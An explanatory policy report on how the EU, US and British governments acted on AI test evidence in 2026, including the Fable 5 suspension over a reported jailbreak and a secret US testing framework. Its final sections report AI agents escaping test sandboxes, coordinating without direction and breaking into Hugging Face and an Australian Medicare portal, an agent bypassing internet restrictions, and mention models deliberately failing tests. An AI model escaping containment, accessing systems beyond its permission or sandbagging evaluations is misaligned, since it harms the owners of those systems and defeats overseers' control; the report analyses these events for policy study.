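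*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the opposite rule might work. A regulator would set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of harm, and developers would have to show that they were below it. The rule is modelled on nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. As an illustration, the paper suggests a limit of 1 in 100,000 for a security disaster caused by AI-enabled biological weapons.

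Testing alone could not show that the risk of a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000. Even if researchers could run harmless trials, each with the same chance of a simulated catastrophe as the real system has of a real one, they would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem because they understand how a reactor works and can calculate how often its parts will fail. Wasil and colleagues want similar evidence about what happens inside an AI model and how its developer trained it, but they acknowledge that the research is at an early stage. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

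A developer could instead present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six British industries already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the possible arguments about AI into four kinds. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Capability tests mainly support the first argument, which the developer can no longer make once a model crosses a threshold.

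If regulators accept only strong proof of safety, requiring it from developers amounts to a ban for now. Supporters such as Miotti would accept that for the most powerful systems, because a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction would leave no chance to correct the mistake. Opponents answer that a ban would also stop useful systems that nobody has shown to be dangerous, and that the same demand would have stopped many technologies in their early years. Karnofsky's point about timing counts against both extremes. If reliable methods are decades away, demanding proof of safety would stop AI for decades, and demanding proof of danger would leave it unregulated for just as long.

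A threshold offers a compromise, because the burden of proof can shift when a model crosses it. Below the threshold, a government that wants to intervene has to show that there is a danger, while above it the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky's example works this way, and European law largely does too.

### The European Union's thresholds

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning that the models' advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the Union. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The burden of proof therefore moves to the developer at this threshold, before anyone has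 tested the model.

Computing power is a convenient trigger because officials can measure it and developers can estimate it before training begins. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer attention. Because such thresholds go out of date, some researchers want governments to review them every few months. Others want much lower thresholds, such as Miotti, who proposes a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin.

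The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its results on benchmarks, how independently it can act and how many people use it. An expert panel can alert the Commission to a model it has missed. A test result can therefore bring a model under the stricter rules, though most of the largest models will already be covered because of the computing power used to train them.

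| Provision of the AI Act | What it allows or requires |
|---|---|
| Article 51 and Annex XIII | Classification by computing power or by other criteria |
| Article 52 | Notification within two weeks; the developer may contest the classification |
| Article 55 | Developers must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft |
| Article 90 | The expert panel may alert the Commission to a risk |
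| Article 91 | The Commission may demand documents and information |
| Article 92 | The Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so |
| Article 93 | The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Article 101 | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the duties in Article 55. It is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show another way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

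The code turns if-then commitments into something close to a legal duty. For each main systemic risk, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the developer must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has yet reached, so that the developer always has a next warning level. The developer must also explain in advance how it will decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. As under the voluntary policies, the developer still chooses the tiers and makes the first judgement, but a public authority can now examine that judgement.

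The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI's first announcement about Astra. It will usually start by asking for information under Article 91. Such a request opens an inquiry and does not mean that the Commission has found a danger. If the answers do not establish whether the developer complies, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 and demand access to it, including its source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the expert panel.

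At this stage part of the burden of proof returns to the regulator. Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict or recall the model, and fine a developer that ignores the request. An inconclusive test like the biology trial would probably not justify such a step. The Commission could more easily act against a developer that had failed to test its model properly, because it would have to prove only that the developer broke its duty, not that the model was dangerous.

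No test result is publicly known to have led the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model by December 2026. The restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra were OpenAI's own decisions. The Commission's powers were only four months old by that December, and an inquiry involving a request for information, an evaluation and a formal measure could easily take longer. New models came out faster, and OpenAI announced, confirmed and released its first Critical model in less than a month.

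## How the United States government acted on test results in 2026

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and in March 2026 the White House published an AI policy framework that opposed new regulation. Yet in June Trump signed an order under which security officials would test unreleased models. Ten days later, a directive from his government led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. The evidence behind the order was public and fairly strong, but most of the evidence behind the directive stayed secret, and an outside expert who saw a report of it thought it was weak.

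### From Anthropic's warning to a presidential order

On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it had already found thousands. The company did not put the model on general sale. By June it had given access to about 200 organisations, including the US government, through Project Glasswing, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Anthropic wanted them to strengthen their defences before such models became widely available.

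Officials called in bank leaders within days, and had better reasons to believe this warning than most warnings from a developer. Anthropic was giving up sales by holding the model back, and AISI tested the model and published its own results the same month. A claim about a software flaw is also fairly easy to check because the software's owner can look for the flaw, whereas officials have no such simple way to check a claim that a model could help make a biological weapon.

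In May news outlets reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review of models before release because of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The president was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled, saying he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which made the review voluntary and gave the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

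Both a 90-day and a 30-day review can be defended. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in 90 days and 1.2 in 30, so a long review would leave hospitals and banks waiting for defensive tools while attackers' tools improved. But 30 days include only about 21 working days, and the AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs 20. The order also sets 30 days as a maximum, so a review could be even shorter.

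The order came eight weeks after the disclosure, which is fast compared with the year that California's SB 53 took. But it only required agencies to design the tests and the framework by 1 August, nearly four months after Anthropic's announcement. At the same doubling rate, the best models' time horizon would have almost doubled by then.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), limits the testing to hacking skills and mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. The Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security must develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold of hacking skill above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects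 secret government networks, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has passed the threshold.

Developers can then join a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the text, the 30 days end with the release to partners, though news reports often say they end with the public release. Partners may get the model before the public does, so officials could see it well over 30 days before its public release.

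The order also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, which companies may choose to join, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Another provision calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The testing section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and it does not say what should happen if a test goes badly. For Karnofsky, an if-then commitment needs a capability, a test, someone to judge the result and a required response. The order supplies the first three, but a designation leads only to an invitation to share the model. A developer could give its model to the NSA, be told that it is dangerous and release it anyway. To stop the release, officials would have to persuade the company or find a power in another law, and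 the order expressly leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written to advise US legislators, identifies several weaknesses in the order. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Federal computer systems holding details of powerful models and software flaws could also attract hackers. The paper also notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump rescinded.

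Before the order, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, was already testing unreleased models from five American developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards, and its agreements with them allowed testing in classified settings. The order's main change was to put security agencies in charge. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, only a consulting role.

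### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the president signed the order. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a limited group because it lacks some of Fable's safeguards. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

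A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued a directive applying export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone instead of trying to separate customers by nationality.

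Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence the company had seen, though Anthropic had an interest in making that evidence look weak. The government's letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of one way around Fable's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of it. It also reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed had prompted the directive. By its account, the demonstration found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a safeguard bypass. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

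Officials gave their side mainly in anonymous remarks to the news site Axios, which The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* summarises. They complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could occur and had released Fable without waiting for the new clearinghouse. One official said, "They screwed us." Amazon and other technology companies reportedly provided the tip about the jailbreak.

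The complaint about the clearinghouse is hard to reconcile with the order. The clearinghouse was not due until 2 July, and the testing framework not until 1 August. Under the order, the clearinghouse's job is coordinating software repairs, not approving models. The whole arrangement was also supposed to be voluntary. Officials may still have felt that a company that had welcomed the order should have waited a few weeks before such an important launch.

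The security specialist Katie Moussouris reviewed the report and told The Atlantic that it looked like ordinary defensive work, not a severe jailbreak, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*. She was also one of more than 100 security experts and executives who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and that the controls took tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Her judgement carries some weight because she had seen the report, but she was taking a side in the dispute. The government published no assessment that outsiders could compare with hers.

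Judging by the public evidence, one narrow jailbreak should have changed few minds, since AISI had already got past the safeguards of every system it had tested. If testers can find a narrow jailbreak in 99% of models with inadequate safeguards and 95% of models with adequate ones, finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. It would raise an official's estimate that the safeguards are inadequate from 5% to 5.2%. A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence. If testers could find one in 60% of models with inadequate safeguards and 10% of models with adequate ones, finding one would raise the estimate from 5% to 24%.

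A defender of the directive could answer that the stakes were unusually high, but an official who reasoned this way should have objected before the launch, when the government was helping to test Fable's safeguards. Only those safeguards kept users from exploiting hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called the strongest of any model. If the possible loss was ten times as large as for an ordinary model, the threshold for action would be a tenth as high, and an estimate of 5.2% would be more than enough, as would the initial estimate of 5%. Secret evidence of something worse than Anthropic described would be a better justification, but nobody outside the government can tell whether there was any.

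Access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the directive (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The Commerce Department never explained the controls, and Anthropic still did not know the reason for them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Other developers therefore could not tell what standard their own safeguards had to meet.

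### Whether officials should have such discretion

The main argument for letting officials act this way is speed. The directive took effect within hours, while the voluntary order took eight weeks and a new law would probably have taken a year or more. A dangerous capability can spread far in that time. Officials may also have intelligence about a foreign group that they cannot share with a company with foreign employees. Rules written in advance may not cover the danger that appears, and a measure that lasts 19 days is easier to undo than a statute. Because Anthropic kept control of Fable's weights, a suspension could still work after the release.

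Even a short suspension has downsides, though. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the model, and some of them were repairing software with it. If the government can withdraw a product without giving reasons, companies can't tell how to avoid the same treatment, and officials can use the power to punish a company they dislike. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. The directive may also discourage companies from looking for dangers, since they have now seen that reporting a narrow flaw in their own model can lead to its suspension.

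Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. To let the government act quickly as well, Congress could allow a short emergency hold that lapses unless officials give their reasons to a court. But Winter and Bullock feared that a government could abuse this kind of emergency power, and the court would still need a way to judge secret technical evidence.

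The suspension may also have made the government's review less voluntary in practice. A developer that skips the review now has to consider that officials blamed Anthropic for not waiting, then took its product away. The Congressional Research Service suggests that legislators examine how the suspension affects compliance with the order. If the suspension made companies more willing to submit their models, the government would see more test results, but companies would be cooperating partly out of fear of a power with no published limits.

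### A testing framework that the public may not read

The administration finished the framework on schedule. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House would discuss it with companies on 4 August, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details that morning.

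More than a month later the framework was still secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish what a review found, say whether it led to any changes, or even disclose that it took place. The public knows about GPT-6 Astra's review only because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it, calling the process "productive".

On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and later sued. In September the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that nearly all the content was blacked out and that the pages revealed little beyond the names of two officials involved. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration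 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal in a letter dated 30 October, with an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post about the letter, gives the contents of the index.

| Withheld record | Length | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
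|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework for covered models | 7 pages | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; confidential advice and deliberation |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May | Confidential advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

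The index shows that officials were clearing partners for early access by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. They were therefore using the arrangement, but the index does not show which models the arrangement covered or whether any test result changed a release.

There are good arguments for keeping much of this secret. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models to answer them, or to get them wrong on purpose. Foreign intelligence services would learn from published scores which models were most worth stealing. A list of trusted partners would show hackers which organisations had early access to a powerful model and might guard it less well than its developer does. Companies are also likely to share more about a model's weaknesses if they trust the government not to tell their competitors. According to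 the letter, disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

These arguments apply better to test questions, results and names than to the rules of the process, such as how long a review lasts, what officials do with a bad result and how a developer can contest it. The government says it could not separate any releasable part from the rest, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim. Semafor pointed out that a company not invited to the August briefing has to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

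Protect Democracy's lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that secret criteria invite corruption and abuse, as well as mistakes that openness could have prevented. Such mistakes are a particular risk with AI tests because the tests so quickly become too easy for new models. When the newest models solved Zero Energy at once, AISI could tell the public and other testers that the simulation was already too easy for them. If the same happened to the NSA's benchmark, only people with a security clearance could notice.

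### The government's testers stop publishing

CAISI began under Biden in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its main work has remained testing models for skills relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons.

In April 2026, the month of the Mythos disclosure, Collin Burns lost his job as the centre's director after four days. He had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, and had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

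In June, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Testing continued inside the government. At the officials' direction, the centre had already taken down its May announcement of agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted model testing to give more weight to security. Some colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

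The pause made the Fable suspension harder to judge, because the centre was the main civilian body in the US government with the skill to check the reported jailbreak and tell the public what it found. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. OpenAI wanted policymakers to strengthen the centre, although a stronger centre would examine OpenAI's models more thoroughly.

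In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November two former government officials said that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

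Critics of this arrangement fear that political staff could alter or soften findings that might embarrass the technology industry. Its defenders argue that people close to the president get more attention and perhaps more money. The centre receives only $10 million a year. Both effects are plausible and could occur together. When a test result reaches the president's advisers the same day, there is almost no evidence lag, and an isolated agency in another department may never be that fast. But if the testers depend on those advisers for their jobs, the advisers have less reason to trust a result that suits them, and Congress and the public have hardly any reason to trust it.

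Congress could make the centre more secure by establishing it in law, because without a statute an administration can reorganise it as it pleases. Some legislators have drafted bills to do this, but none had passed by May.

### Britain's institute publishes but cannot block

The British government, by contrast, gives AISI about eight times the American centre's budget but no power to block a release. AISI publishes many of its results and relies on developers for early access. It can warn developers about weaknesses it finds and advise ministers, but developers decide what to do.

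When test results are published, people can act on them without waiting for the government. A hospital's security manager who read AISI's April findings on Mythos Preview could have strengthened the hospital's network. Other researchers could check whether the tests supported the conclusions, and officials in countries without a testing institute could use the findings. After the Zero Energy tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued practical advice. Readers did not have to take that advice on trust, because AISI had also described what its simulation left out.

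AISI may get access to models more easily because it has no power to block them. A company has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to an adviser than to a regulator that could forbid it. The institute's staff also have less reason to play down a worrying result to avoid a dispute over a ban. But a developer can ignore AISI's advice, and another government can restrict AISI's early access to models, as the Trump administration did until October 2026.

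In the Fable case, AISI had tested the model's safeguards before the launch but could not have stopped it. The US government had the power that the British lack and stopped it within three days, but published no findings to support the decision. A government that uses this power could also publish its assessment, with the dangerous details removed. Critics have reason to want this, and officials have reason to resist it, because it would make weak decisions harder to defend.

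### What else could explain the government's actions

The timing suggests that the evidence about Mythos prompted the order. The White House opposed new regulation in March, but in May it was considering a compulsory review, reportedly because of Mythos. The order's focus on hacking and on repairing the systems of banks, hospitals and utilities also fits this explanation. Warnings without a comparable demonstration had much less effect. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development, but the White House pressed ahead. CBS News attributes this to the White House's belief that the country must outpace China.

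Still, the change was only a partial reversal. The March framework had recommended that the government draw up plans with industry to deal with security concerns, and CAISI already had a testing programme. The evidence about Mythos may have sped up a policy that officials would have adopted later.

It does not explain why the order was so mild, but lobbying might. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, had warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation, and the shorter review would fit with industry pressure. But Trump gave the same reason for cancelling the May signing, and he had held that view long before Mythos. Some companies also did not want weaker oversight; OpenAI, for example, supported the testing centre. The public record does not show how far lobbying, rather than Trump's own convictions, shaped the order.

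The government also wanted to use the models itself. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Criminals could misuse a model that can break into networks, but the NSA could also use it, so the agency would have had two reasons to be interested in evidence of that capability. This may help to explain why the NSA's director decides which models qualify, and why the order leaves out biology even though developers had been taking precautions against biological misuse since 2025. A more innocent explanation for the omission is that CAISI was already testing for biological risks. However, the order's provisions for rural hospitals and community banks suggest that the government wanted more than access for itself.

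The dispute with Anthropic explains little about the order, which applies to every developer and which Anthropic welcomed, but it is a more plausible rival explanation for the Fable suspension. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still open in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, although Anthropic said that model could also do what the demonstration showed. If officials had applied one standard to both companies, they would have had to explain why they treated the two models differently.

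Hostility alone does not explain all the facts either. Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government at the time, and the controls ended within three weeks. Distrust can also affect officials who are judging the evidence honestly rather than using it as a pretext. An official who believes, rightly or wrongly, that a company hides bad news will think a reported jailbreak more likely to be serious than a colleague who trusts the company would, and will act on weaker evidence.

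Electoral pressure is the weakest of these explanations for the events of June. Congressional elections were due in November. In CBS News polling reported in September, a majority of Americans expected AI to take away jobs, and nearly two thirds thought government policy would probably fail to ensure that people used AI appropriately. But a classified test of hacking skills does not address job losses, and an administration hoping to reassure these voters would have had strong reason to publish its framework.

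Officials' records could show how much each motive mattered. The draft order of 24 May, written three days after Trump cancelled the signing, might show what changed before he signed the final version, but it is among the documents the government refuses to release.

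## Whether accidents persuade more than tests

In 2026 evidence from tests led to an executive order, but the order put no duties on companies. Some people who work on AI policy think governments will go further only after an AI system visibly does harm. When a system does well on a test of hacking skill, an official can still doubt that it would attack anyone or that the damage would be serious. She has much less to doubt if an AI system has already broken into a hospital's computers. Voters can also understand a break-in without learning how a test works.

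### What disasters have done to laws

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely independently of one another. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power wants it. A policy window opens when a new problem or a change of government lets them attach the proposal to something politicians care about, and it may soon close. A disaster can open a window, but Kingdon thought it usually does so only when it confirms a worry people already had or follows similar events.

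Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls such disasters focusing events. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and affects a particular place or group. The public learns of it at about the same time as policymakers. This matters because an industry that hears first has a chance to keep the event quiet or to shape how others understand it.

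Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later the president signed the Oil Pollution Act, after nobody in either chamber voted against the final version. The act made shipowners liable for more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls.

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989. Congress had responded to the Exxon Valdez spill with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but it passed no comparable safety law after Deepwater Horizon. The House of Representatives passed a bill on offshore drilling that July by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department did tighten its drilling rules, using powers it already had.

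The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was larger than the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 but produced less legislation. In 1989 Congress had already debated proposals for years, and the public blamed one company. In 2010 legislators disagreed about offshore drilling itself, and an election that November changed control of the House.

### Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. The models escaped their isolated test environment and coordinated with each other without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and copied four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and learned from OpenAI four days later that OpenAI's agents were responsible.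 Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

OpenAI discovered an earlier break-in only because it then reviewed its records. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

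Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recorded the break-in internally by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. The prime minister's office heard nine days later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

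Accidents can therefore have the same drawbacks as test results. The company may be the only one that knows about them, and officials may not learn of them until months later. The Medicare case was a poor focusing event by Birkland's definition, since OpenAI knew about it at least 29 days before the government did.

The Hugging Face case also belongs on both sides of the comparison, because the accident happened during a capability test. It provided evidence about what the models could do, what they would do unprompted, and how poorly OpenAI had isolated them.

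### What followed

| Date in 2026 | Response | What complicates the link |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Alarming test results for GPT-6 Astra had come out on 7 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it paused its riskier training and halted outside hacking tests | Anthropic's own models had also broken into outside systems |
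| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach | Hawley already wanted federal testing of AI |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses more training and testing of its most capable models | Reports differ on which incident was the cause |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | A prominent resignation and public appeals from AI companies came first |
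| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several AI companies | The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at an Australian parliamentary hearing | The inquiry covered AI in general |
| 10 November | Australia announces plans for an AI safety regulator | The government was already working on national AI standards |

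The companies' pauses came first and had the most immediate effect on AI development. But the August pause followed the test results for Astra as well as the Hugging Face breach, so even that pause was not clearly a response to an accident alone. For the September pause, the Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer, while the Press Trust of India pointed to an agent that had bypassed restrictions on its internet access on 20 September.

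The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*. News of the inquiry came out the day after the accord, which could make it look like a response to the break-ins.

Under the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to accept outside assessments. As NPR noted, Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators after the incidents, so the accord committed them to little more. Donald Trump did not have to change his mind much either. On 14 September he had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and the accord fits his preference for letting the industry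 police itself.

Australia went further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the planned regulator could penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from a review it ordered after the breach, including one to consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects of the breach were minor but similar incidents elsewhere might be more serious. His government was therefore responding to the possibility of greater harm, which Birkland's definition allows for.

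But earlier in 2026 Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI oversight, and Australians were already wary of AI. In a JWS Research survey in August, before the Medicare breach became public, 44% saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The breach seems to have strengthened a plan the government already had, and legislation is not due until 2027.

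### Comparing the break-ins with Mythos Preview

Trump signed the executive order 56 days after Anthropic's disclosure about Claude Mythos Preview. The White House accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The test evidence therefore produced a faster response. That response was arguably also more substantial, because the order gave government agencies tasks with deadlines, while the accord consists of promises that no court can enforce.

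The response time depends on which events mark its start and end. OpenAI announced its first pause 33 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Australia announced its regulator 61 days after OpenAI's email, but companies will have no new rules to follow until Parliament passes a law. The quickest government action of the year, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, followed a report of a jailbreak, not an accident.

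One comparison would be weak evidence even if nothing else had differed between the cases. Suppose one hypothesis is that tests and accidents are equally likely to produce the faster response, and another is that accidents produce it in three comparisons out of four. A faster response to the test has a probability of 50% under the first hypothesis and 25% under the second. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should therefore still give the second a probability of about 33% after seeing that result.

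Much else did differ. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over fears that AI would get out of control, and other current and former employees of AI companies also spoke out. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were soon working on an AI safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people familiar with their talks said the resignation was the main motive. A resignation, like a postponed release, can persuade because someone gives something up, but it is neither a test nor an accident. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours who wants AI development to slow down, thinks the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, but nobody can separate their effects.

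The order of events also matters, because by July officials had spent three months hearing that AI models were dangerously good at hacking. The break-in may have alarmed them more because the tests had prepared them for it, or less because it no longer surprised them. Both cases also involved hacking, so we can infer little from them about how governments would respond to evidence on biological weapons.

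Some politicians used the accident to argue for more testing. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wanted a vote on a bill they had introduced the year before, which would set up a federal programme to assess AI systems. Kingdon would expect this, since they had a solution ready and the break-in gave them a chance to promote it. It also weakens the contrast between accidents and tests, because an accident can persuade legislators that they need better test results.

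### Congress before and after the November elections

Congress did not use the chance to act on AI before the elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that his chamber would not take up the issue before a six-week recess. Senator John Kennedy, whose own bill would make companies keep a "kill switch" for their systems, thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably until the new Congress met in January, as Everett and Gold reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026).

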